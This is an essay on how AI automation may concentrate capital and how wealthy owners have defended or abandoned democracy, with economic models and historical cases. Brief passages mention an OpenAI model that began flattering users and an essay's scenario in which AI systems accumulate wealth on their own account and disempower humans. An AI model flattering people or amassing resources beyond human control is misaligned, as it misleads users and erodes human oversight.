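
*AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek regulatory capture, meaning influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate them. This could weaken democracy even if no company came close to a monopoly.

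### Why AI companies might keep competing

Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. Using rough figures, they suppose that a leading model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in more than $10 billion. A single company would then spend $6 billion to serve everyone, while two companies with half the customers each would spend a total of $7 billion, or 17% more. Many markets support several competitors despite some duplicated costs.

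The calculation leaves out research, which every competitor has to pay for. If each company spent another $5 billion on research, one company would spend $11 billion in total and two would spend $17 billion, or 55% more. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that leading AI companies currently lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses mostly to spending on research and growth.

Their stronger argument is that companies behind the leader can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for about $125 million in two years. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a company that spends far less than the leader can still come close. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported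 that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the cost of DeepSeek's research, but later developers could use the published methods without repeating all that research.

One company might still monopolize AI if each new user improved its product, as each new member makes a social network more useful. Goldstein and Salib doubt that users' data is important enough for this to happen. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good problems and ways to check the answers than on conversations with millions of users. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models began to flatter people.

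The industry's short history supports them. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had more money and computing power than any start-up and had just invented the design that nearly all language models now use. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for GPT-5, the more capable model that replaced it in August 2025.

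Goldstein and Salib imagine a scenario in 2045 to show how competition could limit AI companies' share of the gains from automation. World output has risen to $672 trillion, about six times today's. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. Together they keep about 0.06% of world output as profit, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

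Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes much less competition. In his simulation, the owners of AI take about an eighth of output as rent, meaning income beyond what they would earn in a competitive market. That is about 200 times the profit share in Goldstein and Salib's scenario. If the owners' power over prices grows as automation spreads, their share rises to a quarter of output or even approaches half. Neither the one-eighth figure nor Goldstein and Salib's is a prediction from data, and the gap between them comes almost entirely from their different assumptions about competition.

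Thin profits would leave AI companies with less money to spend on politics, but the companies could still have great power. Goldstein and Salib describe the four companies in their scenario as immensely powerful. If a company did $10 trillion of work a year, stopping that work would cause enormous damage even if its own profit was small. This leverage would be much weaker if customers could switch to a rival within days, but they would need a model compatible with their existing systems and enough spare chips to run it. Competition tends to eliminate spare capacity that nobody pays for, so a country could have cheap AI and still be vulnerable.

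Goldstein and Salib limit their study to the market for general-purpose models. They accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker, might take the gains instead. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that one AI developer will dominate the economy, but it doesn't settle whether someone else will.

### Wealth can concentrate without a monopoly

If competition makes AI cheap, the firms that use it will save money, and competing with each other may lead them to pass the savings on to their customers. But if nobody earns a wage, nearly all income will go to the owners of machines, data centres, land and other property. Competition would affect which owners received that income, but would do little for people who owned nothing.

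Capital is much less evenly distributed than the ability to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, the coefficient is above 0.9, which is about what it would be if a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal amounts. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

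These figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), which revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing unless a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because the need for workers limited what extra machines could earn, but probably right about an economy in which machines need no workers. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors could end up owning nearly everything.

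Small differences in returns can compound into large differences in wealth. If two families start with the same fortune and reinvest everything, but one earns 10% a year and the other earns 7%, the first will be four times as rich as the second after 50 years and about 16 times as rich after a century.

The wealthy may already have better opportunities to invest. Forethought's interview with Trammell, *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, covers how private investments are concentrating wealth. Anyone with a little money can buy shares in a public company, but ordinary savers usually can't invest in a promising company before it goes public.

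Inequality might not keep growing. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a scenario in which everyone has an equally good AI adviser and so gets the same return on their wealth. Everyone's wealth would then grow at the same rate, and the relative gaps between people would stay as they were when human work lost its value. Large families might also break up fortunes. If each generation had four children and divided its wealth equally, each great-grandchild would inherit one sixty-fourth of the original fortune, before any growth.

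Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates Trammell and Patel's claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from their claim that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He points out that whether these claims hold depends on several things, including how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Someone could accept the forecast about labour and still doubt that inequality would grow without limit.

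Ownership can also be very unequal while many people are rich. The richest tenth of American adults is more than 25 million people, and the richest hundredth is more than 2.5 million. They would not all work in one industry or support one party. So the figures on inequality do not show that a handful of people would own the economy, although Rau and Stokes's findings suggest that inequality on this scale would still make democratic erosion more likely.

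Rich democracies that import their AI could be in a worse position. In Wossnig's simulation of a country like Britain, payments for AI flow abroad, and foreign owners gradually use their gains to buy up the country's capital. They eventually own about 70% of it, or nearly all of it if the payments grow as automation spreads. These results depend on the assumption that AI suppliers earn a rent, which a competitive market might eliminate. If this did happen, the country would lose many of the domestic owners who might fund opposition parties or sue the government. Foreign owners might prefer to make a deal with the ruler or leave.

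### Could citizens own the machines?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* concludes that only policies that share capital income are likely to reduce inequality permanently after full automation. These include universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in the machines, and a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Wossnig finds that a government with adequate taxes could also save its surpluses to build a public investment fund.

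A private company could promise to share its profits. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned any further profit to a charity. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* calls this about as socially responsible as an AI company can be, and criticises OpenAI for announcing plans to change it. Some investors had wanted the cap removed. Such a promise matters more as the company becomes more valuable, but it also becomes harder to keep, because investors gain more by changing the terms.

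All these proposals could replace some of the income that people get from work. They would do less to replace workers' leverage, and only some forms of ownership would give citizens a say in how companies are run:

| What a citizen has | Income | Control over firms | Power to stop production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job | Yes | Usually little | Yes, immediately, if enough others join |
| A benefit from the state | Yes | None | None |
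| A stake in a public fund | Yes, if the fund pays out | Whoever runs the fund votes | Only through whoever runs the fund |
| Individual shares | Yes | A vote, which counts for little alone | Slowly, if enough shareholders agree |
| A key to computing power | Yes, if others will rent it | None | Yes, if the state can't override the key |

Even the income from a public fund may be insecure. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. Alaskans could vote against him at the next election, an option that people who relied on such a fund would not have after an authoritarian takeover.

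Control of a public fund could itself help a leader take over. If one fund owned 40% of every company in the country and the government appointed its managers, a leader who appointed loyalists would have great influence over every board. The fund alone would bring the Herfindahl index of owners to at least 0.16. Four independent funds with 10% each would contribute only 0.04, and a leader would have to capture all four to get the same influence. If voters elected each fund's trustees in a different year, capturing all four would take longer.

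Giving shares directly to individuals avoids that danger, but a few buyers can end up with most of the shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, or put them into funds that failed. Within a few years, a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's most valuable industry, partly through later deals with the government. A ban on selling the shares would have kept ownership spread out, but people could not have sold them for cash in an emergency.

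Shareholders' control also depends on the law. Behar (2026) argues in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism* that a share brings the right to elect directors, ask for information and raise concerns with managers, and that the Trump administration is taking such rights away. Whether or not he is right about the administration, a government that controlled parliament and the courts could take away shareholders' votes and still let them collect dividends.

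Owning shares is an especially poor substitute for being able to strike. A strike stops production, but when a shareholder sells in protest, someone else buys the share and the machines keep running. Citizens could also refuse to fund new machines, but this would take effect slowly. Suppose 5% of a country's machines wear out each year and firms buy new ones equal to 8% of the stock, so the stock grows by 3%. If citizens supply 40% of the money for new machines and all of them stop, purchases fall to 4.8% and the stock shrinks by only 0.2% a year. A strike by 40% of the workforce could shut down much of the economy on its first day.

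A majority of shareholders could order a company to stop work, but they would have to organise a vote, and the managers would have to obey. If the managers refused, the shareholders would need a court to enforce the decision. A ruler who had already defeated the courts could tell the managers to keep the company running.

### Would owners stay in control?

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disputes the view that humans will remain in charge after full automation because they will own the capital. It compares these future owners to European aristocrats on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, who dominated politics and owned most of the land, then the most important form of capital. Industry also needed large investments, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to profit from it. But they lost most of their relative power over the next one or two centuries, peacefully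 in many countries.

Part of the essay's explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and the people who understood them were often newcomers. Even an investor who diversified would have missed much of the growth, because many new firms were private or financed themselves from profits. Landlords could charge industrialists rent, but they could not claim all the gains because they did not know how much a factory could earn on a given site.

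If newcomers gain even a small share of the economy in each round of economic change, the original owners' share will eventually become small. Owners who keep 99% of their share each round will have half of it left after about 69 rounds. If they keep only half each time, they will have about 3% of it left after five. The essay suggests that existing owners usually capture less than half of the value from new growth. If AI made the economy far more dynamic, new industries might replace old ones every few years.

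The comparison with aristocrats has weaknesses. One reader replies that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, though another points out that this ignores the many families that revolutions and land reforms ruined. A public fund could also do better than the aristocrats if the law required every new company to give the fund 10% of its shares at its founding, because the fund would not need to guess which industries would succeed.

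If the newcomers were people, they might even be good for democracy, because a constant supply of new fortunes would make it harder for a few families to own everything permanently. But according to the essay, many of them would probably be AI systems that earn and reinvest money on their own account. This would require governments to let AI systems own property, or fail to stop them, so it is less certain than the aristocracy's loss of power was.

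The essay's last objection applies even if the original owners keep every share. Owners know much less than managers about what a company is doing, and an investor with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. Automation could widen this gap. *How to Count AIs* proposes companies that identifiable people would own but AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate that allowed it to sign contracts and spend the company's money, and the manager could pass some of these powers to other AI systems. The owner would be entitled to the profits but would not make most of the decisions, and might not even understand them.

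Another reader of the essay on capital ownership thinks AI could instead solve this problem. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, owners would not have to worry about managers pursuing their own interests. The owners of half the capital would then have half of all managers and workers devoted to making them richer, an advantage no aristocrat ever had. Whoever owned the machines when human labour lost its value would therefore keep their power. Ordinary citizens would benefit only if they already owned a large share by then and the machines followed their instructions rather than those of whoever ran the fund on their behalf.

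## Why would wealthy owners defend the rule of law, and when would they not?

Wealthy owners have a strong reason to defend the rule of law, since a ruler who is not bound by it can take far more from them than voters usually do. They may still fail to defend it, because a ruler can favour some owners while robbing others, and some owners profit from weak courts. Automation would probably give owners more reason to fear such a ruler while reducing their power to stop one.

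### Fear of the state

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich turn against democracy because they fear what the poor will vote for. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ansell and Samuels think the more important conflict is among the well-off. They argue that democracy tends to emerge when groups that are getting rich but have no say in government fear losing what they have earned. A merchant who has just made a fortune has much more to lose than a poor family, and a dictator can't make a binding promise not to seize it. The economist Mancur Olson found no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property.

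Their earlier paper, *Inequality and Democratisation*, models the argument with three groups. A landed elite rules and takes a share of everyone else's income. The owners of industry can accept this or rebel, and the richer they are compared with the landowners, the more likely a rebellion is to succeed. The poor majority plays no active part in the basic version.

Suppose the landowners take 30% of the industrialists' income, while a government run by the industrialists would take only 10%. If the industrialists earn 100, winning would save them 20, so a rebellion that costs 8 makes sense only if it has at least a 40% chance of success. If their income doubles and the cost stays the same, a 20% chance is enough. Their chance of success has probably gone up too, because they can spend more on fighting.

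This explains why some very unequal countries became democracies. Britain's Gini coefficient for income was 0.51 in 1867, when Britain extended the vote to many working men in the towns. China's was only 0.24 in 1880 because nearly everyone was poor, and China had few newly rich people to make political demands. Using data from 1850 to 1993, Ansell and Samuels estimate that a dictatorship with income inequality near the top of the range was four to six times as likely to become a democracy in a given year as one near the bottom. High rural inequality had the opposite effect, making democracy eight to twelve times less likely. Neither result remained statistically significant when they controlled for both the fixed traits of each country and events that affected all countries in the same year, although this also removed a third of their cases.

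The findings give less reason to think that owners will defend elections. Income inequality made full dictatorships more likely to become partial democracies, but only slightly more likely to become full democracies. We would expect this if owners wanted protection for themselves and cared little whether everyone else could vote.

Owners who have a reason to demand democracy under a dictator do not necessarily have a reason to defend it later, when they already have courts and representation. In a conference draft, *Inequality and Democratic Survival* (2015), Ansell and Samuels found that democracies with high rural inequality were more likely to collapse, but that income inequality made no difference. Landowners had paid little tax under dictatorship, and they feared that democracy would tax their land and let their workers leave. Urban owners disliked paying for benefits that went to everyone,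 but they valued secure property and public spending on things they used, such as education. The result suggests that rich urban owners have not been a danger to democracy on average, but it is much weaker evidence that they have saved it.

### Hayek and Friedman on dispersed power

The economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman made a broader case that private wealth protects political freedom. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that a millionaire has much less power over his neighbour, or even his employee, than the lowest official who can use the force of the state. He reasoned, much as Dahl later did about jobs and credit, that people can leave a private employer but not a state that employs everyone.

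Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that political opposition costs money. In a market economy, people with an unpopular cause need to persuade only a few rich backers, whereas in a state-owned economy they would have to persuade the government to pay for its own opponents. Having many owners makes it much more likely that a cause will find a backer. If each owner has a 1% chance of backing it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one backer is about 5% with five owners and more than 99.9% with a thousand.

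Friedman considered capitalism necessary but not sufficient for political freedom. The political scientist José Kaire found that repression often grew after dictatorships privatised state companies and opened their markets, although many of Friedman's readers had expected it to ease. In an interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) gives Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal as examples. He says that about half of autocracies had a similar experience, and later that most of those that liberalised did.

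He argues that new business owners threaten the party officials and generals who keep a dictator in power. To reassure these insiders and keep their support, the dictator cracks down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents did this to opposition groups they had tolerated for years. Where the insiders were weak, the leader had no need to appease them.

Kaire's evidence shows that creating private owners is not enough to restrain a ruler. It comes from countries where a dictator already ruled, so it does not refute Hayek and Friedman's claim about established democracies. Kaire also points out that new industries can give leaders new allies. In China, the state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs. If the new rich owe their success to Xi, he may depend less on the old party elite. A democratic leader could gain similar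 supporters among AI companies that depended on government favours, as they do in Carvalho's scenario.

### Would an owner gamble on a dictator?

In the earlier worked example, elites kept 50 under democracy after automation and 76 under repression. That comparison assumed that the new regime would leave them alone. Suppose instead that an owner is promised 76 by a would-be dictator who may later take nine tenths of it, leaving 7.6. If *q* is the chance that he does so, an owner who cares only about the average outcome is indifferent between the two regimes when:

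76(1 − *q*) + 7.6*q* = 50

This gives a break-even risk of 26 ÷ 68.4, or about 38%. Most people are more cautious with their whole fortune. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to the owner, which economists call logarithmic utility, the condition becomes:

ln 76 − *q* ln 10 = ln 50

The break-even risk is now ln(76 ÷ 50) ÷ ln 10, or about 18%. A cautious owner would therefore prefer democracy even if the dictator had an 80% chance of keeping his word. The answer depends heavily on how much democracy leaves the owner:

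| Owner keeps under democracy | Break-even risk if indifferent to risk | Break-even risk with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9% | 4% |
| 50 | 38% | 18% |
| 30 | 67% | 40% |

Wealthy owners who pay modest taxes would accept a dictator only if they were almost certain their wealth wouldn't be seized, while those who lose most of their income to taxes might accept one they thought fairly likely to seize it.

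The calculation leaves out the fact that a dictator can also imprison owners, which should make them more cautious. It also leaves out timing. An owner who expects ten profitable years before the dictator takes anything would accept a higher risk. Owners may also misjudge the odds. Someone who knows the future ruler personally may believe his promise to take only other people's property, but no court will be able to enforce that promise after the takeover.

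One owner's choice usually doesn't decide whether a takeover succeeds, though the calculation also assumes that it does. When it doesn't, opposing the takeover may only make that owner the first target for expropriation, so even an owner who strongly prefers democracy can keep quiet.

### Wealth that can leave the country

Boix argues that owners fear voters less when they can move their wealth abroad. This ability also protects them from dictators. In *A Review of Inequality and Democratization*, a University of Oxford interview, Ansell mentions members of the Chinese and Gulf elites who buy homes in London as places to flee to. People with an escape route may be less eager for democracy at home. But a dictator also gains less from power if his richest subjects can send their money abroad, which could make a takeover less attractive.

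Suppose the owner in the example keeps half their wealth abroad, where neither voters nor the dictator can take it. Under democracy they then lose 15 instead of 30 and keep 65. If the dictator turns on them, he can take nine tenths of only 38, which leaves them with 41.8. The break-even risk falls from 38% to 32% for an owner who is indifferent to risk, but rises from 18% to 26% for a cautious one, who will accept more risk because the money abroad limits the worst loss.

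Owners who leave also become less able to help those who stay. They can still fund a newspaper from abroad, but they no longer employ the government's critics or have much domestic investment to withhold. Mobility helps democracy most when owners can credibly threaten to leave but few have done so.

### How a ruler divides owners

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. In its game, a ruler can violate the rights of either or both of two groups of citizens. A group suffers some harm by resisting, and resistance removes the ruler only if both groups take part. If each group expects the other not to resist, neither does, and the ruler can violate the rights of both. If both groups will resist a violation against either one, the ruler has no reason to attempt it.

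The ruler's best strategy is often to rob one group and share some of the proceeds with the other. Suppose he wants to take 10 from the banks and offers the exporters 3 to stay out of it. Resisting would cost each group 1, so helping the banks would cost the exporters 4, including the lost bribe. If being robbed later would cost the exporters 10, they would help only if abandoning the banks raised the chance of that by more than 40 percentage points. The ruler will therefore try to convince the exporters that robbing the banks doesn't make them more likely to be next.

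Weingast's solution is for citizens to agree in advance on what counts as a violation. A rule that no government may seize property without a court order is useful partly because everyone can see when a government breaks it. The exporters then know that the banks have seen the violation too, and neither has to guess where the other would draw the line. A democracy is stable when officials obey such limits out of self-interest, because they expect resistance if they don't. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) also connects legal order with coordination.

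Executive aggrandisement is hard to resist for the same reason. When a leader changes a court's membership by a lawful vote, owners can easily disagree about whether the change is a threat. An exporter with no case before the court may think it harmless, while a bank that has one may be alarmed.

*Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) models a country with weak institutions where two oligarchs, very rich owners with political power, get to choose their ruler. Each can produce goods or try to grab what the other has. Both would be better off if both produced, but each does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, so they would like someone to stop them both.

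In Guriev and Sonin's model, a weak dictator can't stop two oligarchs from grabbing each other's property, because either one can remove him. A strong dictator can stop them, because they can remove him only by acting together. But he needs to keep only one of them happy, so he can rob the other. No dictator can promise both to protect the oligarchs from each other and to leave them alone himself. The oligarchs can easily replace a weak dictator with a strong one but can't go back, so they may put up with insecure property under a weak one, even though it makes them both poorer.

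Most of Russia's oligarchs took the risk of supporting Vladimir Putin's presidential campaign because he promised law and order. In 1996, one of them had said that he and six other bankers controlled half the economy. By 2007, two of those seven had gone into exile and one was in prison.

Working courts and regular elections give owners a government that is strong enough to stop them from robbing one another but can be removed without a conspiracy. This is the best reason for owners to value democracy as well as law, since a strong ruler who never faces an election can also replace the judges.

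### Are a hundred owners safer than five?

Suppose a takeover fails if at least 60% of the major owners resist it, by funding the opposition, refusing to cooperate and taking the government to court. Each owner decides independently. The chance that enough of them resist depends on both their number and their courage:

| Chance that each owner resists | Success with 5 owners | Success with 100 owners |
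|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |

With more owners, the proportion that resists tends to be closer to the average. If the average is 70%, a hundred owners will almost always reach the 60% threshold. If it is 50%, they will almost always miss it, though five owners might reach it by chance. Economic diversity therefore makes the outcome more certain, but whether that outcome is good depends on what the typical owner would do.

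This differs from Friedman's argument about patrons, which required only one willing backer out of a thousand. With many owners, somebody will almost certainly pay for an opposition newspaper, but most of them may not stand up to a government that ignores it.

Owners would also tend to react alike, because they read the same news, talk to one another and watch what happens to the first person who objects. Suppose the government arrests a well-known owner, and this is equally likely to outrage the others, giving each a 90% chance of resisting, or to frighten them, giving each only a 50% chance. Each owner's average chance of resisting is still 70%, but resistance by a hundred owners now succeeds only 51% of the time, down from 99% if they decided independently. With five owners, the chance of success falls only from 84% to 75%, so most of the protection from having many owners depended on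 the assumption that they decide independently.

Favours are just as effective. If each owner the ruler hasn't won over has a 70% chance of resisting, resistance succeeds about 79% of the time when he has won the loyalty of 10 of the 100 owners, but only about 20% of the time when he has won over 20. He can therefore make resistance likely to fail by winning over only a fifth of the owners. He would have plenty to offer them, including public contracts, licences and tax exemptions.

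Acting together can also help owners. In the earlier example, a hundred owners who each have a 50% chance of resisting succeed only 3% of the time. If a court ruling against the government moved them all in the same direction, to either a 90% or a 10% chance each, they would succeed about half the time. Business associations could have a similar effect if they let owners promise publicly to support one another. A ruler would therefore have good reason to target the courts and the associations before anyone's property.

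### Owners who gain from weak law

The owners discussed so far all wanted secure property, even if some were too frightened to fight for it. But very rich owners can protect their property privately by hiring guards and lawyers or cultivating friends in government, and they can use the same people to take property from others. Sonin (2002), in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, shows that owners above a certain level of wealth may prefer the state to protect property badly.

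In his model, each owner divides their resources between production (*k*) and private protection (*h*). An owner's final share of the country's capital is proportional to *k* × *h*^θ, where θ measures how much private protection matters. If the state fully protects property, θ is zero and nobody needs to spend anything on private protection.

Suppose one rich owner has 4 units of capital and four smaller owners have 1 each. Under full protection, they invest it all and keep what they have. Now let θ be 1, and suppose everyone spends a quarter of their capital on protection. Total productive capital falls from 8 to 6, because the spending on guards and lawyers produces nothing. But the rich owner gets 80% of what remains:

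| Owner | Capital with full protection | Capital with weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| One rich owner | 4 | 4.8 |
| Each of four smaller owners | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

The rich owner is 20% better off even though the economy has lost a quarter of its capital. Polishchuk and Savvateev reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which unequal ownership or inefficient production can make wealthier owners favour incomplete property rights.

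Sonin had Russia in mind, where oligarchs in the 1990s fought over companies in the courts, through newspapers they owned and occasionally by murder. They also blocked attempts to make property more secure. They had little reason to lobby for independent judges when they could get favourable decisions in other ways.

Sonin's results are more hopeful for democracies. In his model, property becomes more secure as the less wealthy gain political influence, because small owners lose when protection is weak. Concentration of ownership also matters. Sonin cites research finding that the ten largest families controlled 57.7% of corporate assets in Indonesia. In a rich democracy with thousands of substantial owners, fewer would be big enough to profit from weak protection, though the very largest, who have the most money to spend on politics, might still profit.

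Owners can also come to prefer weak law because of what they have already done. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang?*, ask why Russia's mass privatisation did not create the powerful group of owners demanding the rule of law that many people had expected. An owner who got a factory could invest in it or strip it by selling whatever was valuable and moving the money somewhere safe. Investing paid off only if the law would protect the factory later, and nobody knew whether it would.

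Suppose investing in the factory is worth 12 to the owner with the rule of law and 4 without it, while stripping it is worth 7 either way. The owner will invest only if they think the chance of getting the rule of law is at least 37.5%. Otherwise, they will strip the factory and have little left to protect. They may even want the lawlessness to continue, so that they can strip something else or avoid questions about where the money went. Hoff and Stiglitz find that this can happen even when everyone would be better off under the rule of law.

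Established democracies start with much better courts than Russia had in 1992, so most owners have made investments that depend on the law. But an owner who expects judges to start favouring the government's friends has good reason to become one of those friends. Once owners have spent heavily on connections instead of on their businesses, they have a stake in a system where connections count. Pessimism about the courts could spread in this way even while the courts were still impartial.

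### Owners with opposed interests

Owners in different industries may also disagree about whether other people should have money to spend. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, models an economy in which AI replaces the skilled workers who used to run large companies. The companies save on salaries, but the middle class that bought many of their products disappears. People buy goods in order of need, so the companies that lose their customers are those that make luxuries rather than necessities.

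The owners might respond by blocking AI to preserve skilled jobs or by taxing profits to fund a universal basic income. Suppose each worker earns 10 from unskilled work, and every product sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Without a basic income, people buy the ten most necessary products, and each maker makes a profit of 0.5 per customer. A 50% tax on profits would raise workers' incomes to 13.3, so they could buy 3.3 more products, but each maker would keep only 0.25 per customer.

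The makers of the first ten products would lose a total of 2.5 per customer, while the makers of the others would gain only 0.83. If policy went to the highest bidder, the makers of necessities would win and there would be no basic income, which is what Saint-Paul finds when owners compete by lobbying. If the makers of necessities expected a generous basic income to follow automation anyway, they might pay to block AI instead. If a single maker of luxuries decided policy, they would choose AI and a tax just high enough for people to afford their product, provided the state could collect the tax.

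The model supports the claim that owners would not act as one class after automation. The effects of their disagreement are less reassuring, because the owners who do not need a middle class outbid the others. Saint-Paul assumes that the oligarchs already rule, so he does not ask whether they would support a takeover, but his result suggests why some might oppose one. The makers of luxuries want the basic income and are outbid, but they could win an election because voters want it too. They therefore have a reason to defend elections, which owners who care only about secure property may lack.

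### How automation changes what owners want and can do

Owners' tolerance of democracy has depended partly on the kind of workers they needed. Boix (2023) traces this through two centuries in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*. Britain's early factories relied on low-paid, unskilled workers, and labour's share of national income fell from around 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845. Industrialists joined the old elites in opposing votes for everyone. Twentieth-century assembly lines required people who could read instructions and repair machines, so wages rose. The average yearly wage in the American car industry went from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. The working class was now large and fairly prosperous, so owners had less to fear from elections.

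Full automation could end that arrangement. Suppose voters who had lost their wages raised taxes until the owner in the earlier example kept 30 instead of 50. The break-even risk for a cautious owner would then rise from 18% to 40%. Boix does not think technology alone determines the outcome, because a rich country can better afford to compensate people who lose out. An automated economy might grow enough to support voters well at a tax rate that owners could accept.

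Automation would also change what a ruler gets by seizing a company. Much of the value of a software firm or a hospital today lies in its staff, who can resign, work badly or emigrate. Suppose a company earns 100 a year, and 70 of that depends on people who would leave if the government took over. Seizing it brings in only 30. If machines do the work, the ruler might get 90. If seizure also costs him 50 because frightened owners invest less, he gains from it only when the company is automated. Owners who understood this would trust a dictator's promises less, which should make them keener to prevent a takeover, though they would also be easier to rob if one happened.

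Owners' ability to leave would depend on which part of the business mattered most. A data centre can't move, and in that respect its owner resembles a landowner. An engineer who emigrates takes her skills with her, but a company can send its AI model abroad in hours and still leave a working copy behind. A government that has seized the data centre may then have everything it needs to run that copy. Encryption might prevent this if the company kept the keys out of the ruler's reach, though he could put pressure on any employee or owner still in the country.

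Owners could still threaten to stop investing, and this could do damage faster than in older industries. If a fifth of the country's AI chips wore out or became obsolete each year and nobody replaced them, only about half would be left after three years, compared with about 86% of machinery that lost 5% a year. But owners would have to act together and give up their own profits, and a ruler with tax revenue could order the chips himself, if the few foreign companies that make them were willing to supply him.

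## What have business owners done when democracy was under threat?

Most large owners have kept quiet or come to terms with the government, even in countries with diverse economies. Those who resisted often had little to lose by angering the government or had already fallen out with the ruler. The clearest cases come from countries much poorer than today's rich democracies. The American disputes of 2025 and 2026 involve a rich democracy, but they were about particular uses of presidential power, not whether elections would continue.

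| Case | Economy | What big owners feared | What most of them did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930–33 | Many industries, with overlapping boards | Communists and unions | Gave the Nazis little before 1933, then many made terms | Dictatorship |
| Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, 2003–05 | Poor, with newly private wealth | Rulers who favoured their own circle | Some paid for protests | Governments fell, but democracy did not always take hold |
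| Russia, 2000–04 | Mostly oil, gas and metals | Disorder, then prison | Supported the president or submitted to him | Authoritarian rule |
| Turkey since 2008 | Diverse | Tax inspectors and lost contracts | Kept quiet or sold their media | Weak courts and unfair elections |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | Diverse, with many foreign firms | Special taxes and lost contracts | Kept quiet, and a few switched sides late | Voters removed the government |
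| Singapore since 1959 | Diverse and open to trade | Little | Worked with the ruling party | Secure property and limited competition |
| United States, 2025–26 | Very diverse | Tariffs and retaliation | Stayed out of court | Judges often sided with the few who sued |

### Germany before and after Hitler's appointment

Germany had a large and varied industrial economy, but a small circle of bankers and industrialists sat on many companies' boards. Henry Turner argued in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that large companies rarely gave to the Nazi party before 1933, that only a handful of prominent business leaders gave substantial sums, and that the party raised most of its own money (summarised in Ferguson and Voth's *Betting on Hitler*, 2008). Companies that did give often supported several right-wing parties as a hedge. Before Turner's book, historians had taken it for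 granted that big business paid for the party's rise.

Most historians now accept something close to Turner's view, but *The German Coal Industry and the Rise of Hitler*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that coal industrialists played a key role in financing the Nazis. The paper draws on archives that were closed or only partly open to earlier researchers.

Ferguson and Voth study how much a tie to the Nazi Party was worth to a firm once Hitler was in office. They collected monthly share prices for 751 firms listed in Berlin. They also made a list of businessmen who had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, or had helped them politically, for instance by signing a petition urging President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. They counted a firm as connected if anyone on the list sat on its management or supervisory board, and 115 firms met this test.

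Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Between 10 January and 10 March, shares in firms connected to the Nazi party rose by an average of 7.2%, while other firms' shares rose by 0.2%. The two groups had performed almost equally well in the previous two months. The gap was slightly larger after Ferguson and Voth allowed for company size, dividends and Jewish ownership. It also remained when they matched connected firms with similar unconnected ones, and when they left out firms whose only tie was a fundraising meeting after Hitler took office.

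That meeting took place at Göring's residence on 20 February. Hitler told the financiers and industrialists that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. After he left, Göring asked them for money and said that the March election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. The businessmen set up a campaign fund of three million Reichsmarks. The chemical company IG Farben appears to have given the most, 400,000 marks. Ferguson and Voth attribute 86 million marks of the later rise in its market value, about 215 times the gift, to its Nazi connections.

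The share prices show what investors expected connections to be worth, but not who put Hitler in power. Turner could therefore be right about donations before 1933 even if connections became very valuable afterwards. The definition of a connection is also broad, since a single Nazi supporter on a supervisory board was enough to count a whole company as connected. Connected firms made up more than half of the market's value, but this doesn't mean that the owners of half of German industry had backed Hitler.

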